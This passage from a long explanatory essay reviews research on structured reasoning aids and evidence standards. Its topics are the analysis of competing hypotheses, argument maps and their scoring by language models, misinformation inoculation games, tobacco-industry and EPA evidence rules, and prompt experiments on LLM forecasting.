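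Otzipka and Volbert tested whether ACH could stop expert witnesses from favouring the side that hired them in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (2026). They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them, at random, that the defence, the prosecution's side or the court had hired them. Half used ACH, and half used the standard German method, which also requires experts to consider and reject alternative hypotheses.

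The participants' ratings of the witness's credibility didn't differ significantly depending on which side had hired them, so this measure showed no clear bias for ACH to reduce. But those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the witness than those working for the prosecution's side did, and ACH didn't significantly change this. Since the comparison group was already following a similar method, the result suggests that ACH adds little to a requirement to consider alternatives, but it doesn't show that the requirement itself is useless.

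By 2024 researchers had published six experiments on ACH, in seven articles. Together they suggest that it has little or no overall benefit for people's judgement and may do some harm, although parts of it may be useful. Mandel, a prominent critic of ACH, worked on several of the experiments, but Whitesmith and Lehner's team, who had no obvious stake in his conclusions, also found little benefit.

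The strongest evidence against ACH therefore concerns its accuracy. There is weaker evidence that it adds random error, and no experiment has shown that it shifts people's conclusions towards vague or rare hypotheses. The suspicion that it does rests on the arithmetic of the scoring rule and the lack of a step for base rates. This suspicion deserves more attention now that people are automating ACH, because a program that adds up the ratings exactly as Heuer specified will leave out the supporting evidence, which 19 of the 25 British analysts counted.

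### More flexible methods

If the trouble with ACH is its fixed steps, a looser procedure might work better. Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) developed one called TRACE (trackable reasoning and analysis for crowdsourcing and evaluation), and their early results suggested that a light structure was more effective than a rigid one. When the team later compared TRACE with unaided reasoning and with a technique with a fixed order of steps, people using TRACE produced the best reasoning.

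Unlike ACH, the fixed technique in that experiment had no table and counted supporting evidence when ranking the hypotheses. The result is therefore evidence against making people follow steps in a set order, not against Heuer's scoring rule.

The team also assessed the quality of people's reasoning rather than whether their conclusions were correct. Heuer would probably have approved, since he argued in a 2009 lecture that accuracy was a poor test of structured techniques because analysts can reason well from the information they have and still be wrong. This is fair for a single judgement, but over many judgements good reasoning ought to produce more correct answers. In the tribe experiment, the analysts using ACH were much better at recognising useful evidence but no better at identifying the tribe, so a study that scored only their handling of the evidence would have counted ACH as a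 success.

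## Argument maps: does drawing both sides keep judgement even?

An argument map is a diagram of a claim, the reasons for and against it, and the links between them. Unlike ACH, which does not count evidence in favour of a hypothesis, it shows both sides. Teachers use these maps to help students follow an argument, and developers now have language models draw them too. Seeing both sides at once ought to make people fairer, although whoever draws the map decides what goes in each box, and readers bring their own opinions to it.

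### One reason or three

In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder explain the usual conventions for argument maps. The main claim goes at the top, and lines connect it to the reasons (in green) and objections (in red) below. Each box holds a single claim. A reason often consists of several claims that work only together, called co-premises, which the map groups under one line. Any box can have reasons and objections of its own.

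Suppose a school uses an argument map to decide what to serve for lunch. The top box contains "The canteen should stop serving ham". One reason appears below it, with three co-premises: "Eating ham regularly raises the risk of bowel cancer", "Bowel cancer is a serious disease" and "The canteen shouldn't serve food that raises the risk of a serious disease". Two objections appear beside the reason: "Ham is the cheapest protein on the menu" and "Many pupils would skip lunch without it".

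The co-premises need each other. If ham didn't raise the risk of cancer, the other two would be no reason to stop serving it. Now suppose someone gives each co-premise its own line, as if it were a separate reason. Twardy, in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, describes this as the most common error that students make. The new map contains no new information, but someone who counts the reasons on each side will change their mind:

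| How the case against ham is drawn | Reasons | Objections | Verdict by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reason with three co-premises | 1 | 2 | Keep serving ham |
| Three separate reasons | 3 | 2 | Stop serving ham |

Davies and colleagues teach students to judge a case by its strongest reasons, not by how many there are. Some people may need this advice, as Wolfe and Britt suspected in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (2008) that some students think the side with the most facts wins. In their experiment with 86 students, those who defined a good argument as one that facts can prove were more likely to write essays that left out the other side completely. In a second experiment, 84 people read a text arguing against this view. The text made skilled arguers less one-sided but unskilled ones more so, which fits Mandel and Tetlock's view that a correction's effect depends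 on who receives it. Neither experiment used maps, so neither shows how many people would judge a map by counting its boxes.

### Weighing the reasons

Giving each reason a weight doesn't solve the problem of splitting. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models write reasons for and against a claim and rate the strength of each from 0 to 1. A formula then combines the reasons on each side. If their strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the side's total is:

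1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

If the claim starts at 0.5, its final score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the total for and the total against. A score above 0.5 means the claim is true.

Suppose the reason for dropping ham has a strength of 0.6 and each objection 0.4. The objections combine to 0.64, so the claim scores 0.48 and fails. If the model splits the reason into three parts and rates each 0.6, they combine to 0.94, and the claim passes with 0.65. Splitting would make no difference if the model lowered each part to about 0.26. But the analysts in the tribe experiment gave four possibilities a total of well over 100%, which suggests that people, at least, don't reliably make such reductions.

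A developer can prevent splitting by fixing the number of reasons on each side, as Freedman and colleagues' system allows. If a claim has no good objections, the model may then have to generate weak ones, and the result depends on whether it rates them as weak.

The choice of the top claim matters most when the two sides are equally strong. *MArgE* (2025) describes a system that combines the arguments of several language models and counts a claim as true if it scores 0.5 or more. A claim that starts at 0.5 therefore passes in a tie. The school would stop serving ham if the top claim was "stop" and carry on if it was "keep".

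Mapmakers also decide which premises to leave unstated. Twardy's students learn the Rabbit Rule: "You can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits." Every important term in a conclusion has to appear in each reason for it. The ham map follows this rule on one side only. Its reason includes a premise about what the canteen should serve, but the objection about cost leaves out the premise it needs, such as "The canteen should choose the cheapest protein", which many parents would reject. A careful reader can therefore see more to dispute in the case against ham, though that case may be no weaker. Someone who counts boxes instead of reasons would make the opposite mistake and think the case against ham stronger, because stating a premise adds a box.

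*Show me your opinion* (2016) found that graphic cues alone seemed very important to how people interpreted argument diagrams. Some software lets users thicken a line to mark a strong reason, and a reader may notice the line before reading the reason.

### Better reasoning

Courses built around argument mapping seem to improve students' reasoning. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, pooled 26 studies in which students took a critical thinking test before and after a one-semester course. Their scores rose by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, and by 0.85 in the 15 studies of courses with the most mapping. Other research suggests that students gain about 0.11 from an ordinary semester at university and 0.34 from critical thinking courses in general.

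These comparisons are rough because they involve different students in different studies, and at the time nobody had run a large randomised trial. Van Gelder also developed the method, and an enthusiastic inventor may get better results than other teachers would. Twardy's results partly address this concern. He was a sceptic from a rival university who took over van Gelder's course with little teaching experience, and his students still gained 0.72 standard deviations.

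In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (2018), Cullen, Fan and colleagues compared 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on mapping philosophical arguments with a control group of 56 who didn't. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, at the start and end. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the control group by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The seminar students had started slightly lower, and allowing for this reduces the difference to 1.5 questions. A grader who didn't know which course students had taken also gave higher marks to essays by the seminar students.

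But the students weren't randomly assigned, and those in the seminar spent more than five hours a week on exercises and got detailed feedback. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the maps from that of this practice.

### Better reasoners can still be biased

LSAT questions have right answers, so higher scores suggest that students got better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. They don't show that students became fairer to conclusions they dislike. Wolfe and Kurby (2016) tested the two separately in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*. American students read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence, and judged whether each reason supported its claim. One unsound argument was that television violence doesn't cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males. Half the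 arguments were sound, and equal numbers argued for and against each conclusion.

In all three experiments, students were equally good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones whether or not they believed the conclusion. But they had a lower threshold for accepting arguments whose conclusions they believed, so they accepted more of them, both sound and unsound. Wolfe and Kurby illustrate a shift in threshold with two imaginary students who are equally able to tell sound arguments from unsound ones (both have a d′ of 1.09). One accepts 80% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones, and the other accepts 60% and 20%. A real student might resemble the first when reading arguments for their own side and the second when reading arguments against it.

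In the third experiment, students who did better on LSAT questions discriminated better, but their thresholds shifted with their beliefs about as much as other students' did. The Princeton students could therefore have improved their LSAT scores without becoming more even-handed. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, since in two of the experiments the best discriminators showed less bias on arguments in favour of spanking. Wolfe and Kurby also used only two topics and very short arguments, while argument maps are meant to help with long ones.

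### An argument for a border wall

In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, Cullen and Sharma tested whether a map could reduce this kind of bias. They recruited North Americans online and showed them an argument for building a wall along the US border with Mexico, either as prose or as a map with the same content.

Among people who read the prose, opponents of the wall rated the argument less intelligent than supporters did. Among people who saw the map, views on the wall did not predict this rating. Opponents rated the map 0.63 standard deviations higher than other opponents rated the prose.

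Opponents' support for the wall itself also rose slightly, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale after the map and 0.06 after the prose, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They became slightly happier about the idea of a wall after seeing the map and slightly less happy after reading the prose.

Some of the effects depended on people's scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the tendency to question an intuitive answer. Among opponents with low scores, those who saw the map thought less badly of the wall's supporters than those who read the prose did (a difference of 0.87 standard deviations, p = .03). Opponents with high scores showed no such difference. Cullen and Sharma suggest that reflective people already question their first reactions and so need a map less. That explanation is plausible, but the result is one of many comparisons in a small pilot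 study, and some of those would look significant by chance.

We can learn less about polarisation from this experiment. Cullen and Sharma asked how people felt about the other political camp, for example whether they would be happy for their child to marry a member of it, but they don't report whether the map worked differently for the most hostile readers. They chose a polarising topic and tested only that one, so the results can't be compared with those for a calmer topic.

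A third group saw a jumbled map, which looked similar but had its claims in the wrong places and so contained no argument. Supporters of the wall gave it an average rating of 4.8 and opponents 3.6, much the same pattern as with the prose. This suggests that the proper map worked by making the argument clearer, not by looking clever.

The map may have corrected the opponents' bias, but it may also have made the argument more persuasive than it should have been. To find out, Cullen and Sharma would have to show supporters a map of an argument against the wall, and both groups a clear map of a bad argument. If mapping makes any argument more persuasive to people who disagree with it, someone could favour one side of a debate by mapping its case and leaving the other side's in prose.

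### Seven arguments on each side

Presenting both sides equally doesn't necessarily bring people's opinions closer together. *Biased processing and opinion polarization* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) analysed an online experiment with 1,078 people in Germany. Each person read seven arguments for and seven against one way of generating electricity: coal, gas, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar or biomass. They rated how persuasive each argument was and gave their opinion of the technology before and after.

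People generally found arguments for their own side more persuasive, and this bias was greatest among those with the most extreme opinions. Someone who strongly supports wind power, for example, already accepts most of the arguments for it, so the new arguments they meet are mostly against it, which should moderate their opinion. But they are also more likely to reject those arguments.

Banisch and Shamon built a model of this. If o is someone's initial opinion, from −4 (strongly against) to +4 (strongly in favour), and β is the strength of their bias, the expected change in opinion is:

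2 tanh(βo/2) − o/2

Here tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off. For someone who starts at +2, the expected change is −1 with no bias, −0.24 when β is 0.4 and +0.33 when β is 0.8. The same balanced set of arguments therefore makes a mildly biased person more moderate and a strongly biased person more extreme. For opinions close to neutral, the first term is approximately βo, so polarisation begins when β exceeds 1/2.

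The estimates of β were clearly below 1/2 for gas and biomass, in the range where opinions should moderate. They were slightly above 1/2 for coal, solar and both kinds of wind power, in the range where opinions should polarise. Banisch and Shamon speculate that this is because the public had long debated coal, wind and solar, whereas debate about gas and biomass had only recently grown.

The four higher estimates are so close to the boundary that the division between topics is uncertain. "Polarisation" also describes what the model predicts, and an earlier analysis of the same experiment found no overall polarisation, because some people became more extreme and others less so. The participants were volunteers, not a representative sample of Germans, and they saw the arguments one at a time rather than on a map. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people judge a balanced set of arguments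 in an unbalanced way. Supporters and opponents lean in opposite directions, so this doesn't steer people towards one answer.

### Maps drawn by language models

Language models may also react unevenly to the two sides. *MillStone* (2025) found that a single opposing argument moved GPT and Grok models more, while a single supporting one moved Claude and Llama models more. If a model draws the map, both the arguments in it and the strengths the model assigns to them could therefore tilt it.

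In *Glassbox*, the most recent test of such maps, Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of two models using four kinds of map with their accuracy using ordinary written reasoning, on three sets of questions. With maps that weigh reasons for and against, Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed within two percentage points of its accuracy with written reasoning on all three sets. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better on one set and slightly worse on another, but on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.5%.

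Those extra errors could be mostly wrong "yes" answers, mostly wrong "no" answers or an even mixture. The published figures give only the share of correct answers, so they don't show which. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether maps made by or for language models push verdicts in one direction.

An argument map can include both sides and still favour one, as an example from Glassbox shows. A researcher asks whether to accept a fourth request that month to review someone's work. The model's first map doesn't connect the two supporting reasons to the claim, so only the objections count. Other models, acting as judges, reject this map, and the corrected version gives "accept" a score of 40%. The researcher then raises the strength of one supporting reason, about having enough capacity, from 0.60 to 0.90. The model adopts the change and drops an objection, and the score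 rises to 63%.

Changing the value is useful if the model's estimate of the researcher's free time was too low. But a researcher who just wanted to say yes could make the same change. Glassbox displays the old value beside the new one, so a colleague could at least see which assumption had changed the answer.

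## Does demanding more evidence sharpen judgement or only increase rejection?

An argument map shows people the reasons on each side but leaves them to decide how strong a reason has to be. Other procedures raise that standard by telling people to check a story for signs of manipulation before believing it, or to give less weight to a study whose effect is small or whose data are secret. A stricter standard improves discrimination (how well people tell true claims from false ones) only if true claims meet it more often than false ones do. If both meet it about equally often, people just reject more claims, true and false alike.

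Psychologists have tested demands for more evidence on people reading headlines, and American officials have tried to write other such demands into government policy. The experiments are easier to interpret than the policies because the researchers know which headlines are true.

### Learning to spot fake news

In the free browser game Bad News, players run a fake news operation for about 15 minutes and gain followers through six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, takes about five minutes. Both draw on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weak dose of manipulation prepares people to resist it later.

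Researchers usually tested the games by asking people to rate the reliability of headlines from 1 to 7 before and after playing. Ratings of fake headlines fell, which looked like success. Ratings of true headlines sometimes fell too, but some researchers left the true-headline ratings out of their main analysis or didn't report them.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. They treated each point on the seven-point scale as a possible cut-off for "true", and for each one plotted the share of true headlines rated above it against the share of fake headlines rated above it. The area under the curve measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one (counting ties as half), so it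 is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. They separately measured the lean towards either answer, from −1 (towards "true") to +1 (towards "false").

In one experiment, 58 people who played Bad News had an average area of 0.88 both before and after the game, but their lean went from −0.16 to 0.14. The overall results were similar. This table gives the average changes in standard deviations, and the comparison groups either played Tetris or did nothing:

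| | People who played the games | Comparison groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = .61) |
| Shift towards "false" | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = .01) |

The games clearly made people more suspicious. Whether they also improved discrimination is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the difference in discrimination, which is consistent with a modest benefit.

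The original researchers were optimistic because belief in fake headlines generally fell further than belief in true ones, but a change of threshold can produce this pattern by itself. When the very credulous judge described earlier became stricter, the number of true claims accepted fell from 95 to 75 and the number of false ones from 61 to 25, with no change in discrimination. Someone comparing the falls of 20 and 36 would wrongly conclude that the judge had learned to recognise falsehoods. Higham therefore recommends against measuring discrimination by the difference between average ratings.

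Six of the eight groups that played the games already leaned slightly towards "false" on average before playing, which makes it less likely that a further shift in that direction was a useful correction for too much trust. That initial lean may partly reflect the tests, most of which contained more fake headlines than true ones. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, warns that such a mixture can create the appearance of general scepticism.

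Most ordinary news, by contrast, is true, so extra suspicion causes more mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 stories are false, the unaided judge from the first section, who accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, would make about 205 mistakes. With Checklist B, which lowers those rates to 60% and 13%, the same judge would make about 387.

### Fact-checks, tips and news reports

Training other than games can also have this effect. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Different groups saw fact-checks, tips for judging news or reports about the problem of misinformation, while a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones on a four-point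 scale.

The results differed by type of post. In the United States, fact-checks that named the person responsible for a false claim lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.11. Ordinary news reports about misinformation lowered belief in both almost equally, by 0.14 and 0.13 points. Only the fact-checks improved Americans' ability to tell true statements from false ones, and in Poland the news reports made people worse at it. In Hong Kong no effect was statistically significant, and in the United States all the effects had disappeared a week later.

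Hoes and colleagues measured discrimination as the difference between the average ratings of true and false statements, so Higham's objection applies to their study too. But it's hard to see how reports that reduce belief in both equally could sharpen anyone's judgement.

### The developers' reply

The developers of Bad News accepted that their game might make people too sceptical, and tried to fix this by adding an exercise in which players rate headlines and then find out whether they were right. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across six experiments, players who received this feedback were better at telling real news from misinformation than those who only played. In the four experiments that ran inside the games, most of the improvement came from recognising real news.

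The gains were small. In the largest of these experiments, with 2,558 players, the game alone shifted players towards "false" by 0.35 standard deviations and didn't improve discrimination (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025, *Re-examining the bad news game*). With feedback, the shift was 0.16 and discrimination improved by 0.06. In another experiment with feedback, discrimination improved by 0.19 and players became slightly more trusting.

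More broadly, the developers reply that the critics reanalysed too few studies. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the critics' own theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Yet *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter and no better at discriminating. It also found that paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without changing their threshold, which suggests that some of their errors come from not trying very hard.

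The psychologist Tom Stafford finds the developers' analysis rigorous and says it made him more favourable to inoculation. But he also points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more experiments with the same flaw doesn't remove it.

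An Indian study of the game Bad News shows how much the choice of headlines can affect results. Its 1,002 participants were much better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing (by 0.45 standard deviations), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and gave half of them the sets in reverse order. The area under the curve, which measures discrimination, was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and participants did not become significantly more likely to answer "false". This is a weak test of the game because each set contained only two true headlines and there was no comparison group, but it is a good reason to distrust the larger study.

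Both the critics and the developers have a stake in this dispute. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) amended their declaration of interests in *Author Correction* to disclose funding from Meta, a potential conflict because Facebook's owner has commercial reasons to care how people fight misinformation. These interests don't settle who is right. For now, the evidence that the original games improve discrimination is mixed, and the evidence for adding feedback is better because the two camps agree on it.

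### Why warning signs may not help

The critics have developed training of their own. In *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026), people studied headlines labelled true or false, then classified new ones and learned at once whether they were right. Nobody told them what to look for. The first of three experiments found weak evidence that the training helped people tell true headlines from false ones. The effect was smaller in the second, after the researchers added badges for good performance. In the third, they put the hardest headlines first and found strong evidence of improvement.

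A list of warning signs might fail because true headlines often show the same signs. Bad News teaches people to be wary of emotional language, but when other researchers analysed 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable outlets, they classed 52% as negative, 30% as positive and only 18% as neutral. If 82% of true headlines are emotional, someone who rejects headlines for being emotional will reject most of the true ones. Even if every false headline were emotional too, noticing the emotion would multiply the odds that a headline is false by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2.

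K-Dense's red flags could have the same problem. Causal language based on correlations is a useful warning only if false claims contain it much more often than true ones, but both true and false claims about diet usually rest on correlations.

### Imagining the opposite result

Another kind of instruction asks people to examine their standards without raising them. In Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), *Considering the opposite*, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Without special instructions, people tend to find the study on their own side more convincing and end up with stronger views.

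Lord and colleagues told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Telling people to be unbiased made little difference, while asking them to imagine the opposite result largely removed the bias. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The two experiments had 150 participants in total, according to a library record of the paper.

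The successful instruction is a mental swap test. It is more balanced than many "consider the opposite" prompts, in which people only look for reasons a conclusion might be wrong. Someone who imagines the result reversed may find that they were too harsh on one study or too kind to the other.

The death penalty experiment, however, measured even-handedness rather than accuracy, so a participant who dismissed both studies as worthless would have counted as even-handed. Even-handedness is still worth having when there is no agreed right answer, as in many disputes about public policy.

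### The tobacco industry's rules for epidemiology

In public policy, the people who propose a standard of evidence often have a stake in what it will reject. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*, used tobacco companies' internal documents to describe an extreme case. In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. Philip Morris then set up a coalition for "sound science" with a public relations firm, and recruited other industries and causes to obscure its role. In Europe, the company promoted a code of "good epidemiological practices".

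Much of what goes by that name is uncontroversial, such as writing down a study's methods in advance. But the campaign also included a proposal to discount relative risks of 2 or less. A relative risk is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the rate among people who aren't, so a value of 2 means the rate is twice as high among exposed people.

Some individual studies of passive smoking have reported relative risks of about 2, but pooled estimates are much lower. *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke* (Hackshaw, Law and Wald, 1997) combined 37 studies and found a relative risk of 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.36) for non-smokers who lived with a smoker. A companion paper on heart disease by Law, Morris and Wald estimated a relative risk of about 1.3. Under the proposed rule, regulators would have discounted both results,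 however many studies agreed.

These percentages can represent many people. If 10 in every 1,000 non-smokers would get lung cancer anyway, a relative risk of 1.24 adds 2.4 cases per 1,000. Among 10 million people who live with smokers, that is 24,000 additional cancers.

### Is 2 a reasonable cut-off?

The rule isn't bad just because Philip Morris wanted it. Tobacco companies had some fair complaints about the science, such as the EPA report's use of 90% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%, which makes it easier for a result to look significant.

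The number 2 also has a respectable use in court. If a relative risk is R, then on the simplest assumptions (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed people are due to the exposure. That share is more than half when R is above 2, so some American courts have asked for a doubled risk before accepting that a product probably caused a particular person's illness. With a relative risk of 1.24 the share is about 19%, and a non-smoker with lung cancer couldn't show by this method that a spouse's cigarettes were probably responsible. But a regulator wants to know whether smoke causes cancer in anybody, and it would do so even if it caused only 19% of the cases among exposed people.

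A better argument for the rule is that hidden differences between groups can explain a small effect more easily than a large one. Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that another factor can fully account for a relative risk of 9 only if it is at least nine times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. It's hard to think of anything nine times as common among smokers that could cause so much lung cancer. A factor need only be 1.24 times as common to account for a relative risk of 1.24, and many habits might be.

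The size of an effect is therefore real evidence, but a strict cut-off wastes much of it. Suppose that 100 suspected hazards are real and 100 are not. The relative risks that studies report are typically 1.4 for the real ones and 1.05 for the others, with a good deal of scatter (a standard deviation of 0.25 on a logarithmic scale). The cut-off then has these effects:

| Accept a hazard as real if its relative risk is above | Real hazards accepted | False hazards accepted | Wrong verdicts (of 200) |
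|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 73 | 30 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 8 | 69 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 93 |

Discrimination (d′) is 1.15 in every row. On these invented figures, a cut-off of 2 is best only if a false alarm is ten times as harmful as a missed hazard. A tobacco company might well weigh the two errors that way, but most non-smokers would not.

Regulators can better tell real risks from spurious ones by using other kinds of evidence. Hackshaw and colleagues found that a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer rose with how many cigarettes their spouse smoked and how many years the couple had lived together. They also estimated the effect indirectly, from the much larger risk among smokers and the amount of smoke non-smokers take in. This gave an excess risk of 19%, close to the 24% they had found directly. A rule that discounts every relative risk below 2 gives regulators little reason to look at such evidence.

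The industry also probably wouldn't have accepted its rule when the rule weakened its own arguments. Tobacco companies argued that diet might explain the link between passive smoking and lung cancer, since people who live with smokers tend to eat less fruit and fewer vegetables. But studies of diet and lung cancer usually find effects smaller than a doubling or halving of the risk, so a company that discounted all such effects would have had to give up this explanation.

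The rule does pass Slate Star Codex's test for isolated demands for rigor in one respect, because it would apply to pesticides and air pollution as much as to tobacco. Its supporters lost nothing by this consistency, because a product stayed on sale by default whenever a study failed to meet the rule's standard.

### Data that others can check

Later proposals concerned access to data rather than the size of the effect. In 2018, the EPA drafted a rule that would have required the data behind important regulations to be public. The final rule, issued in January 2021 in the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, told staff to give greater weight to studies whose data on doses and effects other scientists could check.

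The rule lasted less than four weeks. A federal court in Montana held that the EPA had wrongly treated it as a matter of internal procedure. The new administration then asked the court to cancel the rule, and the court did so on 1 February 2021.

Defenders argued that people who have to obey a regulation should be able to check the science behind it. In psychology, asking for data might also help readers tell strong studies from weak ones. *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence and the Quality of Reporting of Statistical Results* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) looked at 49 psychology papers and found weaker evidence and more apparent errors in those whose authors wouldn't share their data.

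Critics replied that medical studies often keep data private because the researchers promised their participants confidentiality, which has no bearing on the quality of the research. The best-known example is the Harvard Six Cities study (1993), which followed about 8,000 American adults and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on it to set limits on fine particles in the air. Industry groups demanded the data for years, and Harvard eventually gave confidential access to a team organised by the Health Effects Institute. In 2000 that team reported essentially the same result.

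This history partly supports both sides. The reanalysis made the original finding much more credible, but the 2018 draft would have counted against the study anyway because the data still weren't public. The final rule was more reasonable because it gave some credit for restricted access, though it would still have given less weight to older studies whose participants never agreed to any sharing.

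Emails obtained by the Union of Concerned Scientists show that, before the 2018 draft was published, a senior EPA official warned colleagues that its requirement could disrupt the approval of pesticides. The official had previously worked for the chemical industry's main trade association. The EPA bases pesticide approvals largely on companies' own studies, and companies treat much of the data as confidential. The objection was sound, but public health researchers made the same objection on behalf of their participants, so anyone who accepts it for pesticide companies should also accept it for the Six Cities study.

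### "Gold standard science"

The executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, applies to the whole federal government. It lists nine qualities that science should have, including being reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest. It also requires agencies to publish the data behind influential findings where the law allows. In August 2025, agencies released plans for carrying out the order, and no court had overturned it by the end of that year.

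Defenders of demanding reproducible results can cite *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which reported repeats of 100 psychology studies. Only 36% of the repeats found a statistically significant effect, compared with 97% of the originals. A result that other researchers can reproduce is more likely to be true, so the demand should help separate true findings from false ones wherever people can repeat the study. But nobody can repeat an oil spill, and repeating a 20-year study of air pollution takes another 20 years. In such cases the demand mostly delays a verdict, which favours whatever policy is already in place.

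Few critics object to the nine qualities. Brian Nosek, who led the psychology project, and other scientists attacked the order in the *Guardian*. They were mainly concerned about enforcement, because the order puts a senior official chosen by each agency's head in charge of handling alleged violations. All research has some uncertainty and most has some limit on its data, so an official who dislikes a finding can nearly always find a quality it lacks. Officials could therefore use a standard that is the same for everyone on paper to reject mainly the findings that the government finds inconvenient.

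Four months later, the administration had a chance to apply its standard to a claim it favoured. On 22 September 2025 Trump told pregnant women to avoid paracetamol, sold in America as Tylenol, because of a possible link with autism. Some studies had found an association, but Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024), who studied nearly 2.5 million Swedish children, found a relative risk of only 1.05, and the association disappeared when they compared siblings. The Food and Drug Administration itself told doctors in a letter that nobody had established a causal link.

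A government may reasonably warn people about a risk it hasn't proved if it thinks missing a real danger would be much worse than a false alarm. The EPA reasoned the same way about many pollutants, and the executive order criticises agencies for relying on overly precautionary assumptions. If weak associations are enough for a warning about paracetamol, officials who reject similar evidence about air pollution need to explain why the consequences of error are different.

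## Reasoning instructions for language models on questions with known answers

Researchers can ask a language model the same question under dozens of different instructions and compare its answers with the correct one. Such tests can show whether the instructions change how often the model is right, how sure it is, or which answer it favours. Officials can't repeat a policy decision under a different standard of evidence to make the same comparison.

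### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. All the answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Philip Tetlock, the critic of one-sided training for analysts, was a co-author.

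The control prompt only asked for a probability. The other 37 added or changed an instruction. Some instructions came from research on human forecasters, such as to start from how often similar events have happened, and some came from research on language models, such as to work step by step. A few prompts offered incentives, including an imaginary $100 tip. The models' average Brier scores (the squared distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, only a little better than the score from always answering 50%.

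In the main analysis, 35 of the 37 instructions made no significant difference, and the other two made the forecasts worse. "Bayesian reasoning", which told the model to start with a prior probability and update it after each new piece of information, worsened the score by 0.030. "Propose, evaluate, select", which told the model to write five candidate answers, assess them and choose the best, worsened it by 0.033. A simpler analysis also found small gains from three instructions, two of which asked about similar past cases, but these weren't significant in the main one.

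The researchers then tested 18 longer prompts, including combinations of the most promising instructions, and added two models, o1 and o1-mini, that were trained to reason before answering. None of these prompts significantly improved the forecasts. One of them, a five-step procedure written by superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), made the forecasts worse by 0.023.

### Bolder forecasts

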